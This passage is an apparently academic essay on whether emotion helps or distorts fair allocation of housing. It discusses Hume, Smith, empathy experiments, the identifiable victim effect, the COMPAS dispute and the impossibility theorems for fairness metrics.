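Concern also affects how many flats there are to allocate, because a machine can share out a housing budget without caring about anyone, but somebody who cares has to vote for that budget. Kant thought people had a duty not to avoid sickrooms and prisons, because the painful sympathy they felt there could move them to help when the thought of duty might not. If software deals with A and B, councillors who never meet them may feel less need to pay for a second flat.

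### Where the ends come from

Hume's larger claim is that people use reason to find means, while their desires and aversions supply the ends. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he divides reasoning into two kinds, demonstration, as in mathematics, and reasoning from experience about causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to settle a debt, and the arithmetic does not give him that wish. Reasoning about causes can show that the flat would cut B's risk by 25 points, but this does not matter to anyone who is indifferent to that risk. Hume concluded that a man who would let the whole world perish to spare his finger a scratch need not be reasoning badly.

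The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* sets out his application of this idea to morality in three steps:

1. Moral distinctions can influence what people do.
2. Reason alone cannot influence what people do.
3. Therefore, moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone.

Hume argues in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". If he is right, a being with perfect reason and no feelings could not tell virtue from vice. It could predict everything that would happen to A and B and still have no view about which outcome was better. Kant and many later philosophers reject this argument because they think recognising a duty can itself move a person to act. If they are right, Hume's argument does not rule out a purely rational allocator with ends of its own.

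Hume's view of emotion is hard to use in support of Nussbaum's. He thinks that a passion represents nothing, and that a man's anger no more refers to an object than his thirst or his height does. If he is right, an emotion can't be true or false, and a caseworker could learn from her unease only as she might learn from a symptom. Anyone who holds both that compassion perceives what matters and that feeling makes things matter has to explain how both can be true.

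If feelings settle what matters, their unevenness is a serious problem. Hume observed that people sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, yet praise the same qualities in China as in England. His explanation in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* is that people learn to judge from "steady and general points of view", just as they know that a beautiful face is no less beautiful from twenty paces away. If everyone judged only from their own position, he thought, nobody could hold a sensible conversation. People's feelings often lag behind the corrected judgement. Hume also thought that some passions, such as benevolence, can be so calm that people mistake them for reason, so an official who is proud of deciding without emotion may be acting on one of them.

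Smith compares the correction to eyesight. From his desk, distant mountains look smaller than the room he is sitting in, and he can compare their sizes only by imagining himself somewhere equally far from both. Similarly, to weigh his own interests against another person's, he has to see them through the eyes of a third person with no connection to either, whom he calls the impartial spectator. Smith supposes that a humane European would lose more sleep over losing his little finger than over an earthquake that swallowed China, yet would be horrified at sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. He credits this to "reason, principle, conscience" and thinks benevolence is too weak to explain it. But he also describes the motive as a stronger love, for what is honourable and noble, so his spectator is impartial but still has feelings. In the housing office, the caseworker would try to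 enter into A's and B's situations as someone with no tie to either.

None of this requires the allocator itself to feel anything. Hume's argument shows at most that ends have to come from beings with feelings, such as the members of a city council. Council members can care about homeless people, correct their sympathies as Smith recommends, and write a rule for a machine to apply. Hume's argument is therefore compatible with the claim that a machine needs no motive beyond its objective, because the objective supplies its end, as passion does for people in his account.

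This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the hope that a machine without emotion could work out for itself what is fair. The reply also works fully only if the council can state its aims in advance. When a household has a kind of trouble that the rule's writers didn't foresee, someone has to judge the case afresh, and on Hume's view that requires feeling. A model trained to predict human judgements would still depend on people's feelings.

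### Training empathy

Defenders of emotion still have to answer Bloom's complaint that empathy works like a spotlight. In *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, Peterson (2017) responds to Bloom's early articles on empathy and to similar work by the philosopher Jesse Prinz. He thinks their case depends on treating empathy as a fixed trait, like eye colour. Prinz, for instance, wrote that people can no more overcome its limits than ride a bicycle across the ocean. Peterson compares empathy to courage, which people have to learn to show at the right time and in the right amount. Nobody concludes that courage is bad just because some people are reckless.

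He supports this with studies in which empathy changed. Patients rated doctors as more empathetic after the doctors had empathy training, while medical students became less empathetic in their third year. Children who read Harry Potter novels, which deal with insiders and outsiders, changed their attitudes towards stigmatised groups. In another study, people who had just read literary fiction were better at recognising emotions from pictures of eyes, but Camerer and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate that result.

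These studies cast doubt on the idea that empathy is fixed, but they are much weaker evidence that training can make people empathise evenly, which is what an allocator needs. Only the Harry Potter study bears on this directly, and it measured attitudes, not decisions about scarce goods. Bloom's argument also doesn't require empathy to be fixed. If training works slowly and only in part, an office that has to allocate flats this year may still do better with a rule. One study that Peterson discusses even fits Bloom's preference for compassion. Empathy training made people feel worse when they watched films of suffering, whereas compassion training gave them more positive feelings.

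Peterson is more persuasive when he argues that parochial people have too little empathy, not too much. A caseworker who favours B may feel no more for the child than she should, but lack a similar feeling for A and for the family that will need the next flat. If she stopped sympathising with B, she would treat them all more equally but be no better at seeing what A needs. Nussbaum makes a related point using the ancient philosopher Hierocles, who pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles, with all of humanity in the outermost. In this picture, people develop morally by drawing the outer circles inward. She thinks that people who try to start by caring equally about everyone end up with no urgent concern for anyone.

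Peterson concedes that some moral judgements, such as those about tax-dodging, involve no obvious victim to empathise with, and that questions about large groups or future generations call for abstract principles. Nussbaum concedes that people extend compassion so unevenly that a society should rely much more on well-informed institutions than on personal emotion, but she wants the people who design those institutions to draw on a properly educated compassion. In the housing case, that could mean meeting people like A as well as people like B before deciding how many points an illness or a child is worth, and giving caseworkers a way to report what the form leaves out.

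## What experiments show about emotion in human allocation

Experiments can test both cases. If emotion distorts allocation, stirring people's feelings should push them away from standards they accept, and calming them should bring them back. If emotion carries information about fairness, people with blunted emotions should get some decisions wrong. There is decent evidence that sympathy leads to favouritism, but one of the best-known findings used to support the distortion case has held up badly. Few of the experiments asked anyone to divide a fixed supply among several claimants, which is an allocator's job.

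### A child on a waiting list

The most direct test is in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, Klein and colleagues, 1995). About 60 students heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a painful terminal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. (Sheri and the charity were both invented.) Half the students tried to imagine how Sheri felt, and the other half tried to stay objective. They could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, which would make children with higher priority wait longer. According to Bloom's *Against Empathy*, three-quarters of the students who had imagined her feelings moved her up, compared with one-third of the others.

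All the students heard the same interview, so the empathic ones knew no more about Sheri than the rest, and none of them heard from the other children. In a companion experiment, students assigned a better task to one person and a worse task to another. Those who felt empathy for one of the two were more likely to favour that person, yet they agreed with the other students that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Their favouritism is therefore hard to explain as a difference in values, because it went against their own standard.

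The waiting-list experiment compared deliberate empathy with deliberate detachment and had no group that listened as people normally do, so it can't show how much favouritism ordinary sympathy causes. Even so, *Paradoxes of person‐centred care* (Summer Meranius, Holmström and colleagues, 2020) cites this research when it warns that caregivers guided by empathy may give some patients more attention than others.

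In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson treats concern for a person and the wish to uphold justice as separate motives. On this view, the students still knew what was fair, but their concern for Sheri outweighed their wish to be fair. He also describes an experiment on what arouses such concern, in which women read about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. On a scale from 1 to 7, the women's concern averaged 4.25 when Kayla was described as a 20-year-old student, 5.42 when she was a three-year-old child, 5.22 when she was an adult dog and 4.84 when she was a puppy. If caseworkers react similarly, B's child will arouse more concern than A, a man in his fifties, even when A's need is greater.

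Empathy may also change what seems fair. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* (2026), 27 people rated the fairness of a 90–10 split at an average of 1.15 normally and 2.16 when they felt concern for the person who had made it. Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, found that 10- to 12-year-olds in China accepted more offers that left them with the smaller share after coming to feel concern for the other player. Accepting a smaller share is generous, though, whereas moving Sheri up the list disadvantaged other children. The effect on generosity isn't reliable either. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, found no effect with real money, and Yamamoto and Hashimoto, in *Empathic Concern and Altruistic Allocation Under Loss Framing*, doubt that earlier studies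 separated concern for others from concern for one's own reputation.

### One named child and millions of hungry people

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one named, described person than to a group described by statistics, even when the group's need is equal or greater. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on and around a Pennsylvania campus $5 for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read statistics, for example that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi. Others saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that their money would go to her.

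In the first study, half of the 121 participants also read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In the fourth, 165 people began with either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby". These were the average gifts:

| What people did before the appeal | Gift to Rokia | Gift to statistical victims |
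|---|---|---|
| Study 1: read no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Study 1: read the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Study 4: answered questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Study 4: did arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave Rokia less. Gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed. A third study, with 159 people, had a similar result without any lesson. People gave $2.38 on average when they saw Rokia's picture alone, but $1.43 when the statistics appeared beside it. To test whether people had taken the lesson as a hint to give Rokia less, Small and colleagues gave it to another 99 people. Half read that people react more strongly to individuals, and half read that people react less strongly to statistics. Gifts did not differ significantly between the two versions.

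When people thought more clearly, they kept more of their money instead of redirecting it, which suggests that sympathy had not simply been misdirecting their donations. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so nobody can say whether people gave Rokia too much or the others too little. They suggest that appeals built around one child may be a second-best solution, because people might give less overall without them.

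Donors in these experiments can keep their money, but a housing office has to give the flat to someone. The experiments therefore tell us more about whether voters would pay for a second flat than about who would get the first. When the budget is fixed, whatever one claimant loses goes to another, so greater consistency may simply be an improvement.

The studies also reveal less about emotion than they seem to. In the first one, people's ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between the groups. Feelings and gifts were more closely related among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but this is only suggestive, weak evidence. The fourth study had no neutral group, so the arithmetic may have lowered gifts to Rokia, or the questions about feelings may have raised them.

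Careful thought can also make people more generous. Small and colleagues discuss an experiment by Skitka and others (2002) in which people decided whether AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their infection than to blameless patients. With time to think, liberals helped both groups equally, while conservatives still gave less help to those they blamed.

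### Does the effect exist?

Later research casts doubt on the identifiable victim effect itself. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. With an effect that small (a standardised difference, or *d*, of about 0.10), a random person shown an identified victim would help more than a random person shown an unidentified one about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The correlation was 0.10 for a single identified victim and −0.09 for an identified group.

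Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed these results in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024), adjusting for journals' preference for positive findings, and estimated an average correlation of 0.002. They also repeated parts of the Rokia research with about a thousand people, after registering their plans so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the data. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations (partial η² = 0.000, with an upper 95 per cent confidence limit of 0.003).

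This replication used hypothetical donations, whereas Small and colleagues had used real money, so both results could be right. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method used in the reanalysis can pull estimates of real effects towards zero. But other researchers have also struggled to find the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In most experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), identifying a child did not make people more willing to donate, even where it made them feel more. This suggests that stronger feelings need not change an allocation.

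People sometimes give large sums to help one person. In 1987, donors sent more than $700,000 for Jessica McClure, a toddler who had fallen down a well in Texas. She became famous partly because the response was so unusual, so her case is a poor guide to how a photograph affects donations in an ordinary appeal. The effect of focusing on one person is probably small in most settings. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) found the same effect in some language models, so a machine would not necessarily be free of it.

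### Compassion fade

Compassion fade is the related tendency to feel less, and help less, as the number of victims grows. *The “Identified Victim” Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) asked people to contribute towards treatment for either one sick child or eight, with the same total needed in both cases. Identifying the victims raised contributions mainly when there was one. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found that people's feelings, measured by self-report and facial muscle activity, weakened as the number of children rose from one to two to eight.

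When other researchers repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's studies with 1,835 Americans, they did not find the same pattern. People offered an average of about $3 of a hypothetical $5, whether there was one child or eight. Offering the same amount is still odd if eight sick children need more help than one. People did offer less when the children were Russian than when they were American (*d* = 0.24).

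The wider literature supports compassion fade better than that replication does. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) combined 95 samples totaling 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims received less help, but that group size had no significant effect on empathic concern. The drop in help seemed to depend more on how good people expected to feel from giving and how much difference they thought they could make.

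People judge impact partly by proportion, so saving ten people out of 200 seems to achieve more than saving ten out of several million. This weakens the case for blaming compassion, because a machine without feelings could easily make the same mistake. If a city told an optimiser to maximise the percentage of homeless people housed in each district, the optimiser would favour districts with few homeless people.

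### Judges after a football upset

Emotions unrelated to a case can also affect how it is decided. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, compared juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. Judges gave sentences about a month longer on average in the week after the team lost a game it had been expected to win. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games expected to be close. The effect came from judges who had studied at the university, and the extra time fell mainly on Black defendants.

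These were real decisions by trained professionals, and a football score is unlikely to affect how serious that week's offences are. But nobody measured the judges' moods, and upsets are rare, so the estimate is based on few weekends. Disappointment is still the most natural explanation, since judges who had studied elsewhere did not show the effect.

Roeser and Nussbaum would not defend this kind of emotion, because a judge's disappointment over football has nothing to do with the teenager being sentenced, whereas a caseworker's unease about B's address responds to something about B. Software would not have this problem, but a model trained on the judges' past sentences could still copy any consistent difference in how they treated Black and white defendants.

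### Brain responses to unequal meals

Some of the evidence that emotion informs judgements of fairness comes from brain scans. For *The Right and the Good*, Hsu, Anen and Quartz (2008) scanned 26 adults while they decided which children at a Ugandan orphanage would lose donated meals. In one choice, they could take 15 meals from a single child, or 13 from one child and 5 from another. The first option takes away three fewer meals, but one child bears the whole loss. Participants generally accepted a larger total loss to avoid a very unequal one.

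Activity in the putamen, a brain region involved in reward, varied with the total number of meals. Activity in the insula, which is involved in bodily feelings and emotion, varied with inequality, and this response was related to how strongly each person's choices avoided inequality. Hsu and colleagues concluded that the sense of fairness is rooted in emotion.

Unlike most of the donation studies, this one had people distribute something among others with nothing at stake for themselves. But the insula also responds to pain, taste and much else, so its activity is uncertain evidence of emotion. A scan also can't show that the feeling came first, since someone might work out that an allocation is unequal and then feel bad about it. The study also doesn't show that the response is a good guide to allocation. Anyone who thinks the total number of meals matters most could object that the participants'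 aversion to inequality left the children with three fewer meals.

Other people's emotions can also serve as evidence. *Children Consider Procedures, Outcomes, and Emotions When Judging the Fairness of Inequality* reports that both younger and older children recognise that a child who gets less will be sadder, but older children rely on this more when they judge whether the division is fair. In principle, a machine could also use such facts about other people's feelings.

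### Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries provide stronger evidence about causes, because researchers can see what changes when a region no longer works. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, often have normal intelligence but show little guilt or compassion.

In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to six patients with prefrontal damage, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it. The patients with prefrontal damage were more likely than the other two groups to approve of harming one person directly to save several, but they still condemned the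 acts that nearly everyone else condemned.

This suggests that an emotional reaction normally holds people back from such harm, but it doesn't show whether they ought to hold back. Someone who thinks numbers should settle these cases could say that the damage removed a bias, while someone who thinks it is wrong to use a baby this way would say that the patients missed something that matters. The same disagreement arises in the housing example over whether to favor need or greatest gain, and testing more scenarios or more patients would not resolve it.

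In economic games, the patients don't calmly choose whatever earns them the most money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept even $1 out of $10. *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (Koenigs and Tranel, 2007) found that seven patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did. One explanation is that they were worse at controlling their anger. *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, 2009) found that patients responded normally when the cash was in front of them, which suggests that their difficulty may lie in valuing money they can't see.

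Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009) tried to measure the change more exactly in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex*. Six patients played several games, and the researchers fitted their choices to a model of how people value unequal payments:

utility = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *x* is the player's own payment and *y* is the other person's. The number α, which the researchers associate with envy, measures how much the player minds having less. The number β, which they associate with guilt, measures how much the player minds having more. Suppose a player can keep $8 and give away $2, or split the $10 equally. The first option is worth 8 − 6β to the player and the second is worth 5, so the player will split the money equally only if β is greater than 0.5.

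The patients gave away less and were less trustworthy than the comparison group. In the model, unusually low guilt explained both differences. Their expectations of other people were still normal, so they seem to have known how people usually behave in these games without feeling the usual pressure to act that way themselves. This fits Hume's distinction between knowing virtue and acting on it.

This evidence is less relevant to a machine that allocates flats, because guilt restrains a player who would like to keep the money, and a machine with no use for a flat has no such temptation. To find out whether the machine would need anything like guilt, researchers would have to study patients dividing goods among other people.

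### Calmer people and machines without emotion

None of these experiments measured what happens when emotion is absent, though supporters of AI allocation sometimes treat them as if they did. The students who tried to be objective about Sheri still had feelings, and a third of them moved her up the list. People who did arithmetic before reading about Rokia had spent a few minutes thinking about numbers, but they still cared about children. The brain-damaged patients had lost more, but they could still get angry, and the damaged region also helps people value rewards, so their injuries affected more than emotion.

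A person who becomes less emotional still has memories, interests and a lifetime of learning what other people object to. Software doesn't start with these. Its decisions depend on its data, objective and training, and the experiments didn't vary any of them. We therefore can't infer from reduced favouritism among calm students that software would be fair, or from patients' odd choices that it would be callous.

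People may not need to suppress their feelings to be impartial, either. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied effective altruists, who try to give where their money will do the most good, and people who had donated an organ to a stranger. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, they concluded that empathy and reasoning work together in this kind of giving. Both groups are unusual and chose to help, so the study can't show that making a caseworker more empathetic would make her fairer.

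The waiting-list experiment suggests a remedy that could apply whether a person or a machine decides. Sheri had an advantage because the students heard only her story. An office could hear from every applicant or from none, and could have someone who hasn't met the applicants check the ranking. A direct comparison with a machine would need caseworkers and software to assess the same households under the same rule. Some households should have a vivid story but a weak claim, and others should have a serious problem that the form doesn't cover, as B did.

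## Why "without bias" presupposes a standard

Researchers who ran that comparison would have to choose the rule before they could say whether the caseworkers or the software had been more biased. In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that every bias is a systematic departure from such a standard. One of the word's earliest uses in English was in lawn bowling. Kelly explains that makers weighted one side of each ball with lead so that it would roll in a curve. To call the ball biased, a person needs some idea of the path it would take without the lead.

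The relevant standard can depend on a person's role. Public Discourse (2023) describes an example of Kelly's in which Frieda is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw him commit the crime.

People with different standards will therefore tend to see bias in each other. Johnson (2024) explains in *Varieties of Bias* that, on Kelly's account, people check their own judgements against their own norms, find that the two agree, and then judge everyone else by the same norms. In the housing office, people who favour allocating by need and people who favour allocating by greatest gain could each accuse the other of bias.

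*Bias*, a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that some systematic departures from a standard are only mistakes. A basketball referee might always blame the attacking player for a certain kind of collision when the defender is at fault under the rules. If he does this equally often to both teams, he is incompetent, but most people would not call him biased. Kelly accepts that his definition differs from ordinary usage in places. The argument here needs only that every bias departs from a standard, and the referee example shows at most that some departures are not biases.

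Johnson defends a rival account, on which a bias is whatever gets a person or machine from incomplete evidence to a definite conclusion. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above, which usually helps it to judge depth. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical cases of bias do not fit this description. But even if Johnson is right, a learning program could not allocate without bias, because it needs biases in her sense to get from past cases to forecasts about A or B. Its designers would need a standard to separate the good biases from the bad.

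### Statistical bias and moral bias

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, apply the same idea to software and describe how statistical and moral standards can lead to different judgements about bias. They cite US figures in which women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but whether either reflects a moral bias depends on what the right distribution would be and what produced the actual one.

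A system can be statistically unbiased and still morally biased. Suppose a city pays people's rent for a year and uses a model to choose the applicants most likely to have their own lease afterwards. If local landlords often turn away members of an ethnic minority, an accurate model will give those applicants low scores, and the city would be refusing people help because landlords discriminate against them.

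Conversely, an algorithm can be made statistically biased so that it is morally unbiased. Danks and London imagine designers training an algorithm to allocate healthcare. Its decisions will affect who is healthy in future, so if the present pattern of health is unjust, the designers might deliberately train it on data that show the pattern they want. The city could similarly score minority applicants as if landlords treated everyone alike. Its forecasts would then be too optimistic, and some of the people it helped would have no lease at the end of the year unless somebody also stopped the landlords from discriminating.

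In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) denies that "bias" has a neutral sense. If he is right, "statistical bias" is a poor name, but the city still has to choose between accurate forecasts and scores that ignore the effects of discrimination.

Training data are only one of five sources of bias that Danks and London identify. An algorithm may use information it should not, or process good information in a way that distorts the result. People may use it in a setting it was not built for, as when a rural clinic adopts a system designed for the resources of a research hospital. They may also misread its output, for example by treating a risk score as a measure of need.

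Sometimes designers cannot avoid every kind of bias. If ethnicity helps predict an outcome but the law forbids using it, using it breaks the legal standard and leaving it out makes the forecasts less accurate. Danks and London point out that it is then unclear what "unbiased" means. Leaving ethnicity out may not satisfy the moral standard either. Johnson imagines an evaluator who hides every applicant's gender and looks only at test scores. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, his method may still be biased against them. A housing office that uses applicants' postcodes could introduce bias in the same way.

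### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over rival standards concerns COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe developed to score criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news outlet ProPublica published an investigation of the program's use in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

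*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) summarises evidence that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among those who reoffended, Black defendants were only about half as likely to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same proportion of the Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

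ProPublica and Northpointe both had their numbers right. Raghavan (2024) writes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict* that they disagreed over how to measure racial bias, not over the data. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants, in which 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants were recorded as having reoffended. She proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect test that satisfies Northpointe's standard must fail ProPublica's.

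### Why the metrics conflict

An example from housing shows why. Two groups have 100 people each, and a model flags the people it thinks are in need.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 50 | 20 |
| People the model flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who are in need | 40 | 16 |
| Precision (share of flagged people who are in need) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Miss rate (share of people in need whom the model fails to flag) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
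| False alarm rate (share of people not in need whom the model flags) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The model is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of people in need. Yet someone who is not in need is four times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2. Chouldechova's formula gives the reason, where *p* is the share of the group that is in need:

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

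For Group 1 this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for Group 2 it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first term differs, and it depends entirely on how common need is in each group. The gap would appear even if nobody involved were prejudiced.

The city could close the gap, but only by making something else unequal. If it kept precision at 80 per cent and cut Group 1's false alarm rate to 5 per cent, the model would have to miss 80 per cent of the group's people in need, so only 10 of the 50 would get help. The city could instead flag 12 more people in Group 2 who are not in need. Both groups would then have a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, but precision in Group 2 would fall to 50 per cent, and nobody in need would be better off.

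The COMPAS data present a similar choice. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same false alarm rate as white defendants, while keeping precision equal for both groups, would raise the miss rate for Black defendants to about 70 per cent. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ. Even small differences in precision allowed a wide range of error rates, so the compromise could be small.

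Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

1. Calibration: among the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30 per cent, 30 per cent are in need.
2. People in need have the same average score in both groups.
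3. People not in need have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal shares of people in need. The housing figures show why. Let *x* be the average score of people in need and *y* the average score of everyone else, with both the same in each group. Calibration means that the scores in a group must add up to the number of people in need, so:

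Group 1: 50*x* + 50*y* = 50

Group 2: 20*x* + 80*y* = 20

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so everyone in need scores 100 per cent and everyone else scores zero. If the groups had equal shares of people in need, the two equations would be equivalent and have many solutions. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares.

The theorem applies no matter who or what produces the scores, so a committee of caseworkers who estimated each household's risk would face the same conflict. An algorithm's failure on one of these tests therefore does not by itself show that people would be fairer.

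### What each metric protects

Equal precision and calibration matter most to whoever acts on the predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score meant different things in different groups, the person using it would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. Equal precision also means that a flat is equally likely to go to waste whichever group it is allocated to.

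Equal miss rates protect people in need by making their chance of being overlooked the same in every group. A city that thinks leaving someone on the street is the worst mistake will probably care most about this measure.

Equal false alarm rates matter most when a flag leads to something unpleasant. A defendant mistakenly rated high-risk may lose his freedom, but someone the housing model flags by mistake may get a flat. With the same false alarm rates of 20 and 5 per cent, Group 1 would have a serious complaint in court. In the housing office, the complaint would come from people in need who missed out because someone else got a flat by mistake. So someone who has chosen a metric for courts may have to choose again for housing. Surveys can show which metric people prefer, but mathematics can't determine which one they ought to prefer.

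A fourth metric, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. This model fails because it flags 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. Whether that is a fault depends partly on whether the groups really differ as much as the records suggest.

### What the records leave out

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision should depend on from what anybody can observe. A university may want to admit students with ability and determination, but it sees only grades, test scores and similar evidence, so it has to assume something about how that evidence relates to those qualities.

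One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the evidence is mostly accurate. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, so any difference in the evidence comes from how society treats people or how they are measured. Some research suggests that verbal questions in the SAT, a US university admissions test, work differently for African-American students. An admissions office that assumes the groups are equal would discount the resulting gap in scores, while one that trusts the test would act on it.

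In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) connect these assumptions to the metrics by asking when a model makes the gap between groups larger than it really is. In the housing example, the share of people the model flags is 30 percentage points higher in Group 1 than in Group 2, which is exactly the recorded difference in need. If the records are right, the model has not widened the gap, but if the groups are equally in need, it has created the whole gap, and only demographic parity would remove it.

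Yeom and Tschantz argue that people who trust the data should require equal error rates, because equal precision permits a gap of any size between groups. Suppose the model flagged only 5 people in Group 2, of whom 4 were in need. Its precision would still be 80 per cent, but it would miss 16 of the 20 people in need. But *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) associates trust in the data with equal calibration. Two people could therefore agree that the records are accurate and still choose conflicting metrics. They would have to decide whether it matters more that a score means the same thing in each group or that the same share of people in need get help.

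The data may also be only partly wrong. Yeom and Tschantz propose a test that designers can adjust for how much the records understate a group. Suppose Group 2 really has 30 people in need, but 10 of them avoid shelters and do not appear in the records. The model's real miss rate for that group would then be between 33 and 47 per cent, depending on how many of those 10 were among its apparent false alarms. A street count could help settle this, so part of the dispute is factual. The COMPAS data have a similar weakness. Chouldechova notes that they record only offences known to the authorities, and that US police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015.

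But "we're all equal" can be a value judgment rather than a factual claim. Friedler and colleagues allow that someone may accept that the groups differ and still think a university should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things applicants could not control, such as bad schools. Treating groups as equal can help disadvantaged people when places go to the most accomplished, but it can hurt them when flats go to the neediest. If the city had 70 flats and gave 35 to each group, at least 15 people in need in Group 1 would miss out, while 15 flats in Group 2 would go to people who were not in need. If past discrimination caused Group 1's greater need, treating the groups as equal would make its effects worse.

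A designer who makes no adjustment is also making a choice. *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, a later version of the argument, points out that accepting training data as given implies that it would be just to reproduce the patterns in the data.

### Biases that fail every standard

Supporters of AI allocation can reply that nobody needs a theory of justice to object to a bribe. Kelly quotes Thomas Jefferson's praise of George Washington, that "no motives of interest or consanguinity, of friendship or hatred" biased his decisions. People can agree on this ideal even if they disagree about whether flats should go to the household with the greatest need, the greatest gain or the best end state. By any standard that a city would plausibly adopt, an official is biased if his decision depends on which household paid him, which one is related to him, or whether his football team lost.

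Noise, though not a bias, is a fault by the same standards. If two offices receive identical files and only one approves the household, at least one has misapplied the city's rule, whatever the rule is. A lottery is different, because the city has chosen to use chance and can give everyone known odds.

The impossibility theorems do not weaken this reply. Raghavan considers whether people could at least agree on a minimum set of fairness metrics to catch the worst systems, and rejects the idea because almost every system would fail one of them. But a ban on bribes doesn't require any rate to be equal across groups, so a city can combine it with whichever metric it chooses. Better prediction also improves results on several metrics at once. If precision rose to 95 per cent and the miss rate fell to 5 per cent in both groups, the false alarm rates would be 5 and 1.25 per cent, and the gap between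 the groups would shrink from 15 points to less than 4. Calling this an improvement still assumes that need is the right thing to predict.

The reply therefore justifies removing much bias before anyone agrees on a theory of justice. Where officials take bribes or decide by mood, software could improve decisions a lot. It would still need protection from the people who control it and from the favouritism in past decisions.

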